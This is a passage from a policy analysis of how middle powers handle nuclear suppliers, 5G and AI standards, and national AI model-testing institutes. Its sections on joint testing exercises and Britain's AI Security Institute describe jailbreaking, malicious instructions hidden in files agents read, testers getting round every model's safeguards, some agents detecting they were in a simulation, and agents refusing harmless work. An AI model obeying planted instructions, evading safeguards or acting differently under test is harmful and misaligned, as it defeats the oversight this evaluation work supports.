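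Several theories predict Kazakhstan's choice of Rosatom. Kazakhstan belongs to a Russian-led military alliance, whose troops helped the Kazakh government suppress unrest in January 2022. It shares a long border with Russia, and the two countries' uranium industries have worked together since Soviet times. Rosatom also offered to finance most of the plant. Because the security tie, the commercial tie and the loan all favoured Russia, we cannot tell from the decision which mattered most.

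The government then chose CNNC to lead two further nuclear projects. Satkaliyev said China had "all the necessary technologies and a complete industrial base", and CSIS suggests that Kazakhstan may be using the Chinese option to gain technology, training and jobs. Kazakhstan seems to be hedging only between Russia and China, since neither the French nor the South Korean bidder won a leading role. More than a year passed between Kazakhstan's choice of Rosatom and the signing of a contract, so the choice of CNNC does not guarantee a Chinese plant.

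If Kazakhstan was hedging, competition from three rival suppliers should have improved Russia's offer, but it did not visibly lead to a larger loan. The proposed 85 per cent is the same share that Russia lent to Egypt and for India's first four reactors. Kazakhstan may have won a lower interest rate or more work for local companies. Outsiders cannot judge this without seeing the contract, and such secrecy makes hedging hard to test in most nuclear deals.

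A signed contract may not produce a plant on time. Rosatom signed a contract with Uzbekistan for small reactors in May 2024, and the two later added large ones. Uzbekistan has postponed pouring the first concrete from March 2026 until at least December, partly because some financial details are unresolved. Counting signed contracts as completed choices would therefore overstate how far Central Asia has committed to Russia.

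### The Emirates and Poland weigh their alliances

The United Arab Emirates did not need a foreign loan. Abu Dhabi's finance department agreed to provide up to $16.2 billion of the $19.6 billion in debt for the four reactors at Barakah, so suppliers could not win the order by lending more than their rivals. In December 2009, a South Korean group beat a French group and an American-Japanese one with a bid reportedly $16 billion lower than the French group's.

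Both groups that lost the Emirati reactor contract to South Korea had backing from a country with military ties to the Emirates. The United States kept forces there, and France had opened a base in Abu Dhabi seven months before the award. If the Emirates had chosen a supplier according to which country protected them, an American or French company should have won. But South Korea competed on security as well as price. It later sent special forces to train Emirati troops, and a former South Korean defence minister revealed in 2018 that the two governments had also secretly agreed on military help in an emergency. A supplier can evidently offer security as part of a sale, and outsiders may not learn of it for years.

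Poland gave more weight to its alliance with the United States. In November 2022 it chose Westinghouse over EDF and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power to supply three reactors for a site near the Baltic coast. Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki linked the choice to the strength of the alliance. Poland borders Russian territory, hosts American troops and had also taken the strictest position on Huawei. Both Walt's theory of threats and patron-client theory would have predicted an American supplier.

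In a 2020 agreement with Poland, the United States had also declared a strong interest in using its Export-Import Bank to support the project, and Bowen and Apostoaei cite press reports that Polish officials expected American financing. The Polish state is nevertheless paying a large share. In December 2025 the European Commission approved about €14 billion of Polish state investment, along with guarantees for the project's debt. Russia had offered to pay for nearly all of Bangladesh's project, but the United States made Poland no such offer, so that cannot explain Poland's choice.

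The alliance still affected the Emirates' programme, though it had more influence on the rules than on the choice of builder.

### The rules attached to a reactor

Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, American companies cannot export reactors or reactor fuel to a country until its government has signed a cooperation agreement with the United States. In a "123 agreement", a country without nuclear weapons promises to use what it receives only for peaceful purposes, to protect it from theft and to allow international inspection of all its nuclear activities. It needs American consent before passing the material to another country, enriching it or reprocessing it. If it tests a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can stop cooperating and demand back what it supplied. Congress reviews each agreement and can vote to block it.

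American nuclear export rules can apply even when a company from another country wins the order. The reactor that South Korea sold to the United Arab Emirates for the Barakah plant was developed from an American design and used American components, so South Korea needed Washington's permission to export the technology. The Emirates' nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, known as a 123 agreement, took effect in December 2009, ten days before South Korea won the contract. Washington could similarly use its control of chips to attach conditions to AI systems that other countries build with American hardware.

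The Emirates also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on their territory. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a plant that makes reactor fuel this way can, with further work, make material for a bomb. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can also be used in weapons. American officials called this promise the "gold standard" because US law does not require it and most countries with 123 agreements have not made it, though Taiwan has.

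The Emirates also accepted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear facilities. Ordinary inspections mainly check material a government has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model protocol to make such concealment harder. A country that accepts it must report on more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, relevant research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, which may reveal undeclared work.

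Saudi Arabia has refused to make the Emirates' promise. It has uranium deposits and wants to keep the option of enrichment. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that the kingdom would seek a nuclear weapon if Iran developed one. Saudi Arabia also had other potential suppliers. Jewell and colleagues found that it had agreements on tangible nuclear work with six countries by 2015, although none had led to a power reactor.

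The United States has eased its conditions for nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the two governments announced that they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation. In a report to Congress that became public in February 2026, the Trump administration indicated that it would not insist on the Additional Protocol. It proposed a separate bilateral safeguards agreement and listed enrichment as a possible area of cooperation. The administration had not yet sent Congress the 123 agreement itself.

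A Saudi exemption could also weaken the Emirates' commitment. The Emirates' agreement lets them ask for new terms if Washington gives a better deal to another Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. A government that accepts strict rules early may reasonably want this protection, but it can cause a concession to one country to spread to others.

### Technology, alliance or conviction

A government might accept stricter rules to obtain technology, to please an ally, or because it agrees with the rules. Wanting reactors cannot explain most acceptances of the Additional Protocol, because more than 140 countries have brought it into force and only 32 have nuclear power plants. Most of the others had no reactor order that depended on accepting the protocol, but they also had little for inspectors to examine, so it placed little burden on them. Their decisions are therefore weaker evidence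 of why governments accept stricter rules than those of countries with large nuclear programmes or ambitions.

Access to technology probably did matter in the Emirates' decision to give up enrichment and reprocessing. They needed approval from a US Congress worried about technology reaching Iran, and every group on their shortlist came from the United States or one of its allies. The promise was also inexpensive, because a country with four reactors can buy enriched fuel for much less than it would cost to make its own. Still, they announced the decision in April 2008, 20 months before they chose a supplier, which could suggest conviction.

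When a supplier asks for less, a country can obtain reactors without accepting stricter rules. Russia is building four reactors in Egypt and lending it $25 billion for them, although Egypt has not accepted the Additional Protocol. Egypt objects to taking on more obligations while Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has kept this position even though it is a "major non-NATO ally" of the United States and has received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid. Similarly, in the Huawei results, most American allies outside NATO did not restrict the company.

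Kazakhstan comes closer to having accepted nonproliferation rules out of conviction. The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk, and the site closed in 1991 after a popular movement against the tests. Kazakhstan then gave up the weapons it had inherited, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later accepted the Additional Protocol. It has had a 123 agreement with the United States since 1999, but it still chose to buy Russian reactors. American aid and security assurances helped persuade it to disarm, so its motives were not purely moral, but it plainly did not accept the rules in order to get an American plant.

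Gibbons finds that close partners of the United States usually joined the non-proliferation regime early, which suggests a larger role for alliances than the Egyptian case does. Japan, for example, brought its Additional Protocol into force in 1999, only two years after the IAEA adopted the model protocol. But Gibbons's definition of closeness includes shared values, so joining early doesn't show whether a partner was following the United States or acting on its own beliefs.

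American and Canadian hints that Japan could lose nuclear supplies were credible because both countries wanted Japan to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Japan had few other suppliers. Washington would have less leverage over Saudi Arabia if China or Russia offered reactors without the same conditions.

The United States has also relaxed its rules for countries it wants as partners. India had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet in 2008 Washington persuaded other suppliers to exempt it from the usual ban on nuclear trade, partly to strengthen ties against China. The exemption did not lead to a reactor order for American companies in the years that followed. By July 2025 Russia had four reactors under construction in India, according to World Nuclear Association's *Russia*. The concession to Saudi Arabia likewise came as Washington was strengthening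 its defence ties with the kingdom. Close ties with a great power can therefore earn a country an exemption from that power's rules, whereas patron-client theory implies that the country would comply with them.

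## What standards bodies decide and what they leave to governments

Standards bodies write most of the technical rules that reactor builders, phone companies and AI developers follow. Engineers and officials from many countries agree on the text of these standards, whereas the conditions in a 123 agreement come from one government. A small power might therefore hope to adopt a standard without siding with Washington or Beijing. Sceptics reply that standards reflect the preferences of whoever can afford to attend the meetings.

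### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A company can ignore most technical standards until someone with power over it, often a customer, requires one. If a ministry writes a standard into a tender, any company that wants the contract has to meet it. Many buyers accept a certificate from an outside auditor instead of inspecting the supplier themselves.

A law can also rely on a standard. The European Union passes laws with general requirements and asks European standards bodies to write the technical detail. The European Commission then checks whether the finished standard matches the law and, if it does, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators must assume it complies with the law unless they can show otherwise. A company may use another method, but it must then prove that the method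 meets the law's requirements.

Trade law gives small states a way to use standards against large ones. A World Trade Organization agreement requires governments to base their product rules on international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. Peru won a case against the European Union on this ground in 2002. EU rules had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, while an international food standard let Peru use the name, with a qualifier, for its own fish. The agreement would help less with AI because it covers goods, and a model that customers reach over the internet is probably a service. It also allows stricter rules for national security, the reason most governments gave for excluding Huawei.

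### One 5G standard and a split over Huawei

The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the common specifications for mobile networks. Its partners are seven standards organisations from Europe, the United States, China, India, South Korea and Japan, and companies take part through one of these organisations. According to 3GPP's working procedures, the partners turn its specifications into their own standards. Delegates aim for consensus, and a contested proposal needs 71 per cent of the votes cast. Hayes recalls in *Procedures for the New Age* that a company once had to send someone to the meeting to vote, even by proxy. Electronic voting has removed that requirement, but a company still needs engineers who can argue for its proposals.

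In 2016 Huawei won support for using polar codes, an error-correction method in which it had invested heavily, in the part of the 5G signal that controls a connection. Every 5G phone in Australia now uses polar codes, although Australia bans Huawei's network equipment.

The United States concluded that leaving standards meetings to Huawei would harm its own interests. After the Commerce Department restricted dealings with the company in 2019, American engineers were unsure whether they could lawfully discuss technology with it in a standards group, and some held back. In June 2020, while the American campaign against Huawei continued, the department changed its rules so that they could take part.

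3GPP kept a single standard partly by not interfering in national policy. If a country's law requires a particular option, such as one for police interception, the specifications must include it, and under 3GPP's procedures the technical groups should not debate whether it belongs there. A small state can therefore get its legal requirements into the standard without winning a vote, if someone drafts the text.

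The mobile industry also tried to certify that equipment was secure. The GSMA, the operators' trade body, runs the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), which audits manufacturers and tests their products against a common baseline. By August 2020, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and ZTE had completed the scheme's assessment of how they develop and maintain products, according to Converge Digest's *GSMA advances its Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2020). Britain had announced its ban on new Huawei 5G equipment a month earlier.

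Huawei has continued to use the scheme. The Swedish company atsec carried out an audit covering Huawei's 5G base stations (GSMA, 2025), though Sweden bars Huawei from its own 5G networks. In May 2026 atsec evaluated Huawei's network-management software (atsec, *Telecommunication Industry*). German operators have agreed to replace Chinese software of this kind.

These governments knew about the certificates they disregarded. Germany has run a national certification scheme based on NESAS since 2022, but its 2021 security law allows ministers to reject a supplier on political grounds even if the equipment passes. An audit can show that a manufacturer handles software carefully, but governments disagreed about what the Chinese government might order that manufacturer to do in five years' time, which an audit cannot show.

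The common standard made hedging between suppliers cheaper. Malaysia could have one 5G network from Ericsson and another with Huawei and ZTE equipment because the same phones work on both.

### Nuclear safety reviews for any supplier's customers

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety standards are meant to prevent accidents and are separate from its inspections for weapons work. They bind the agency and any project it assists. For other projects, they become binding only when a government writes them into law or a regulator writes them into a reactor's licence.

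For countries building a first nuclear plant, the agency has a template covering 19 subjects, from nuclear law and an independent regulator to fuel and waste. It divides the work into three phases. The first ends when the country is ready to commit to nuclear power, the second when it is ready to invite bids, and the third when it is ready to start operating the plant. A government can ask the agency to send a team of foreign specialists to review its progress. Teams have visited Bangladesh, Belarus and Turkey, which bought Russian reactors, as well as the Emirates, which chose South Korean ones, and Poland, which chose American ones. Kazakhstan had its first review in 2016, nine years before it picked Rosatom.

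This is good evidence that a shared standard can let a small state postpone taking sides. Kazakhstan could prepare its laws and train regulators before it knew whose reactor it would buy. But the template is general, and countries that buy a reactor tend to adopt the supplier's rules with it. Turkey licensed Akkuyu partly under Russian regulations, and the Emirati regulator drew on its South Korean counterpart's assessment of a similar plant.

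Governments have also resisted making the system compulsory. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the agency's director general proposed reviewing reactors at random, but member states kept the reviews voluntary. Switzerland then proposed a treaty amendment that would have required safety upgrades at existing plants. The United States and other countries opposed it, and in 2015 the parties adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

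### ISO/IEC 42001 and Europe's late standards

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42, a subcommittee of JTC 1, which the global standards bodies ISO and IEC run together. ISO lists SC 42 as founded in 2017, with the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. Each participating country's national standards body casts one vote. Under ISO's rules, a draft standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. By December 2020 the committee had 31 participating countries, 16 observers and six published standards, according to an archived ISO page.

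SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. An auditor checks, for example, whether a company has assigned responsibility for AI risks, assesses those risks regularly and corrects its mistakes. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. The certificate may reassure a ministry choosing a supplier, but the audit does not measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon.

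A 42001 certificate also does not satisfy the EU AI Act. The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act, as Adam Leon Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Under 42001 a company largely sets its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to other people's health, safety and rights. Adopting 42001 therefore only partly prepares a country's exporters for the European market.

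The EU gave the job of writing its AI standards to JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, and the committee missed that date by a wide margin. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip its final vote if national members had supported it at the enquiry, the stage before the vote. Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). CEN and CENELEC called the change exceptional and temporary.

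The first standard was EN 18286, which covers quality management for companies that provide high-risk AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first in a larger set that will include risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

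By then, a technical committee's delay had helped postpone parts of a law that the EU's parliament and governments had already passed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement both to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

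The delay did not affect the Act's duties for frontier models, because developers can show compliance with those duties through the code of practice. JTC 21 therefore has much more influence over how a European bank uses AI than over how OpenAI tests a new model.

Experts join JTC 21 through the national standards bodies of European countries. If Brazil copied the AI Act and relied on the European standards, it would adopt technical rules it had no vote on. Europeans have also complained about access, and the European Ombudsman took up a complaint about the committee's transparency and range of experts.

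### Shared methods for testing models

No international standard yet specifies how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, or what result should stop a release. The closest equivalent is voluntary guidance that the network of AI security institutes completed in July 2026. It advises outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities, as described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

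The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a document on automated benchmark tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. In February NIST (2026) had noted that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and that CAISI would continue "to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. A government that uses the guidance adopts a partly American method but can still distrust American results.

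Members have also practised testing together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first joint exercise in November 2024. The reports on the next two exercises list the same nine participants, without the United States: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants translated all or most of a set of 699 English prompts into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The team tested them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker than in English, generally by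 no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and were weakest against jailbreaking. In Malay, Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that can use tools to carry out tasks. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger closed model behaved safely in about 46 per cent of cases on average, and a smaller open-weight model in about 23 per cent. These rates were far lower than in the second exercise, but the models and tasks were different. An agent could also fail a task because it refused harmless work or could not do it.

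Each model was tested once on each of only 156 tasks per language, so chance alone could move a pass rate by about eight percentage points in either direction. Small differences between languages therefore mean little. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation. In a separate part of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on hacking tasks, mainly to learn which variables affect the results.

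Human graders are expensive, so testers increasingly use a second AI model to grade the first one's answers. In the agent tests, Seah and colleagues found that these judge models disagreed with humans in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the model and language, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. This cheaper method is therefore least reliable in languages spoken in poorer countries, whose governments are least able to pay for human graders.

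Neither report shows which model received which score, because the participants wanted to improve their methods, not rank companies, so the reports do not help a ministry choose a supplier. Kenya can learn a better way to test models in Kiswahili from the exercises, but it must still decide which models to test, obtain access to them and judge how much risk to accept.

### China's standards work and WAICO

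China is trying to write more of the international AI standards itself. Its market regulator announced in November 2026 that China was leading work on 78 of them, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 cover general matters such as data governance and security, and 49 cover particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. The total includes projects still in progress, and other countries can amend or reject Chinese-led drafts. One of the newer projects, which China proposed with several other countries, is a guideline on risks from generative AI, such as deepfakes.

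Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute also claimed a success in Europe, saying that EU bodies had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, a data-quality standard whose drafting China led, as an important technical reference for assessing compliance (quoted in Fu Lili, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). If so, China has influenced how the EU checks compliance, but a technical reference does not carry the presumption of conformity that EN 18286 does.

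China can also spread its standards without going through an international committee. Fu reports that China is translating 78 of its national AI standards into 12 languages (these are different from the 78 international standards). A city that buys a Chinese traffic system could then write the matching standard into the contract.

WAICO might make this easier. When Xi proposed the organisation to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025, he spoke of cooperation on governance rules and technological standards, according to Fudan University. RCC also lists the interoperability of AI systems among WAICO's main functions. The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) writes that becoming the world's norm-setter for AI would be "no small feat". WAICO has not yet announced any standards.

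WAICO's members could have an effect sooner by voting together in ISO. If 31 countries voted on a draft, eight votes against would block it, and WAICO had 37 members by August 2026. But most of them would first have to start taking part in SC 42, and none of WAICO's known functions obliges them to vote with China.

### Who takes part

Few developing countries are present where these texts take shape. The table counts low- and middle-income countries other than China.

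| Body or meeting | Members or participants | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 3GPP partner organisations | 7 | 1 (India) |
| JTC 1 plenary, São Paulo, May 2026 | 25 participating countries | 4 (Brazil, India, Nigeria, South Africa) |
| Network of AI security institutes, July 2026 | 10 | 1 (Kenya) |

The São Paulo figures come from the attendance list of JTC 1, which oversees many technologies besides AI, so they are only a rough guide to who works on SC 42's standards. Ten of the 25 countries were EU members. Peru attended as an observer. According to an earlier JTC 1 list, Zimbabwe took part in the previous plenary, in Chengdu in November 2025, and Tanzania observed it. Neither went to São Paulo. Countries that come to one meeting and miss the next will struggle to influence a text that takes years to write.

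Money cannot fully explain which countries attended. Luxembourg was represented in São Paulo, but Indonesia, Mexico and Turkey were not, though they have much larger economies and could have paid to send people. They may have lacked specialists or expected little benefit from going.

Supplying the draft also matters more than attending. The United States does not appear among the participants in the last two joint exercises, yet the network's guidance is based on a NIST document. Singapore has six million people and builds no leading frontier models, but its institute ran most of the tests in both exercises and led the analysis. Singapore AISI reports that it has since tested agents for data leaks with South Korea. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reports that the government plans to certify private testing companies. If other countries accept those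 companies' results, Singapore will have a say in whose tests count, which most larger states lack.

Developing countries called for a greater role in shaping AI rules at the United Nations in September 2026, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Kenya's experience suggests what a modest role can achieve. It wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the agent exercise and helped test models in Kiswahili, a language that American and Chinese developers have little commercial reason to put first.

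## Domestic capacity to test AI models

Joint exercises let Kenya help test AI models without a laboratory as large as Britain's. A government needs much more capacity to assess a new frontier model on its own, and few governments have it. Budgets, staff numbers and access agreements show what a testing body could do, but they are weaker evidence of its influence on policy. Ministers decide what to do with its results, as they did with the reports from Britain's Huawei centre.

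### What a full test requires

Testers first need access to the model, and its safeguards must be reduced if they want to measure its most dangerous abilities. If they also hope to influence the release, they need access some weeks before launch. The developer decides whether to grant this access unless the law requires otherwise.

Testers also need knowledge that most researchers lack. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of what is now the AI Security Institute, argued that only governments can run national security evaluations because these require very sensitive information. For example, to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester must know which answers are correct, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret.

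Computing power is a growing expense. The British institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Part of the reason is that a model may succeed only rarely, so testers need many attempts to see what it can do. If a model can break into a practice network on 5 per cent of its attempts, a tester who runs it ten times has a 40 per cent chance of seeing it succeed, while one who runs it 50 times has a 92 per cent chance. If each attempt costs $100, running 50 attempts at each of 200 tasks costs $1 million, and the developer may release a better model a few months later.

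### What a government can do with less

A government without early access can test a model after its release. It can rent a hosted model like any other customer, or download an open-weight one. These tests come too late to affect the launch, but the government can still use them to decide whether ministries should use the model. Governments with only a few specialists can join shared tests, as Kenya did.

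Checking a developer's own report takes even fewer resources. Two or three competent officials could ask how many attempts the developer allowed, whether it tested in the country's main languages, and whether any outsider repeated the tests. But they could not discover a dangerous ability that the developer had missed or left out of the report.

Relying on another state's assessments demands the least domestic capacity, because it requires almost no technical staff. But the government must trust the other state, and that state will have tested for the risks that worry it most. American tests for help with biological weapons would be of little use to Kenya in judging whether a model assists fraud in Kiswahili. A government that relies on American tests also cannot know whether the US softened or withheld a result.

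### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its institute in 2023, and Bloomberg has described it as the best-funded government AI body of its kind. The AI Security Institute lists annual funding of £66 million, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for research grants. It also has priority access to national computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. Its leaders include former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British intelligence agency GCHQ. DSIT (2026), then its parent department, reported that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major frontier developers.

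Part of testing a model is trying to make it misbehave. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts asking a chatbot, in various ways, for help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they turned to an algorithm they had built for the purpose. The institute reports the weaknesses it finds to the developer, which can fix them before launch. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts dozens of vulnerabilities found this way.

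In December 2025 the institute published its first general account of its test results. That year, for the first time, a model had completed an expert-level cyber task, which might require ten years of human experience (CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*). The technology news site DIGIT reported that the length of some cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. The institute's testers had also found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined, although the best-protected ones took hours of expert work instead of minutes. Models have since become much more capable, so a testing body that stopped work for a year would be describing obsolete systems.

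The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. This became a practical problem in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and justified the policy by saying, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. It was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*.

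The White House then reversed its request, according to an 11 October *Telegraph* report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). A day later, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the first press report of the request and the report of its reversal. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had already held back a model when the story broke.

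The September episode suggests that the institute depends on Washington's goodwill at least as much as on that of developers, which commentators usually emphasize. Anthropic had shared models with the institute before and said it was working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1, including to international partners. A developer that wants to cooperate may still refuse a foreign government access if its own government asks it to.

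### Whether a law would help

On 19 October, a week after access returned, the British government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and punish those that refused. It would apply to a foreign developer if, for example, a British energy company used the developer's model.

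Smith objects that Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer and so cannot risk deterring foreign ones. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law cannot explain its 7 per cent. The four-point gap between Britain and the EU is a better guide to the share of releases that such a law might cause developers to delay or withhold, though other laws and commercial reasons could also explain it.

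*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the AI Security Institute's lack of statutory access to models among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts the case for a narrow law but argues that the AI Security Institute should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. Developers may also disclose more to a body that cannot fine them. Parliament could meet both concerns by giving a separate regulator the power to order access and leaving the testing to the AI Security Institute.

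Other jurisdictions already have such powers on paper. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis and requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks. The science ministry can demand documents and carry out inspections, but it promised companies at least a year's grace before any fines.

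A British law would not have settled the September dispute by itself. If London ordered Anthropic to provide a model and Washington ordered it not to, the company would have to disobey one of them, and it has far more to lose in the United States. The law would be more useful against a developer that was reluctant to provide a model but under no government order to withhold it.

### How other countries compare

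No other middle power has disclosed resources on the British scale, though governments report them in different ways. Most of the figures below for other countries date from when their institutes were founded or soon after, so they are a better guide to what governments planned than to what the institutes have now.

| Country | Testing body | Published resources | Role in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
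| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, 2023 | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | Tests models before release, by agreement |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | About 30 staff in late 2025, with plans to expand | Guides to evaluation; joint exercises |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | S$50 million for its host centre, from 2022 | Ran most tests in the last two joint exercises |
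| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | About 30 staff planned at launch | Joint exercises; legal basis since 2026 |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Research funding; joint exercises |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, 2025 | 204.6 million rupees over five years, for a wider safety programme | Research through universities and other partners |
| Kenya | Member of the institutes' network since 2024 | Not known | Wrote fraud tasks; tests in Kiswahili |

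National wealth explains only some of these differences. Canada's economy is more than half the size of Britain's, but its institute's budget of C$10 million a year is roughly a twelfth of the British institute's. India's entire five-year allocation for safe and trusted AI is less than the British institute spends in two weeks, and much of it pays for research on problems such as deepfakes and bias. India has the engineers to do more, but its government has put most of its AI money into computing power and start-ups.

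Funding is also a poor measure of influence, as Singapore's part in the joint exercises suggests. Britain's most widely used contribution may be Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use it, including the American one. A small country that adopts Inspect saves months of engineering, though it still has to decide what to test for.

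### Independence or partnership

Testing capacity could make a country more independent. A government that can examine a model itself does not have to rely on American warnings or Chinese assurances about Chinese AI. Britain's Huawei centre for a time gave ministers a technical argument for resisting pressure from Washington.

Little in the AI record supports this argument so far. South Korea's privacy regulator, not its AI safety institute, suspended new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025 after finding that the company was sending users' data abroad without proper consent. Downloads resumed in April, after DeepSeek changed its practices. South Korea needed a data protection law and competent investigators to do this, but it did not need to measure what the model could do. Malaysia likewise had no evaluation centre when it resisted American warnings about Huawei.

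The opposite argument is that capacity makes a country a more valued partner within a great power's regime. The British institute finds flaws before criminals do, so developers can fix them. It also gives the American government a second set of skilled testers, as well as tools that the American institute uses. On this view, the White House restored British access quickly because the United States was also losing Britain's help, which a ministry that only read test reports could not have provided.

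That is plausible, but no official has publicly given it as the reason. Britain is also a close intelligence partner, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met President Trump two days before the request became public. The episode partly counts against the argument, since Britain's expertise did not stop Washington from making the request.

Which argument is right probably depends on the kind of model. Testers need permission to examine closed American models but not open-weight ones, so a government that wants to test the closed models has a reason to stay on good terms with developers and Washington. A country could therefore use the same institute to cooperate with Washington and to form its own view of Chinese systems. Singapore comes closest to doing both, as it works within the network of institutes and also brings American and Chinese researchers together. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want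 Britain to act as a similar "honest broker" because its institute belongs to neither AI superpower. The institute's need for American approval to see the most important models would make that role harder.

### Pooled testing

Countries that cannot afford an institute the size of Britain's could share one. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that middle powers are stronger when they work together. The European Union has gone furthest, since the Commission acts for all its members. In 2025 the Commission offered outside specialists contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. In October 2025 ASEAN leaders backed a regional AI safety network, which so far mainly helps members cooperate and has no laboratory like the British one.

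The cost looks manageable when many countries share it. If ASEAN's 11 members equally divided a budget the size of Britain's, each would pay £6 million a year, slightly more than Canada spends. But Laos could not pay as much as Singapore, and a country that paid most of the bill would expect to choose most of the tests. The members would also need to recruit about 100 specialists, to whom AI companies could offer far higher salaries.

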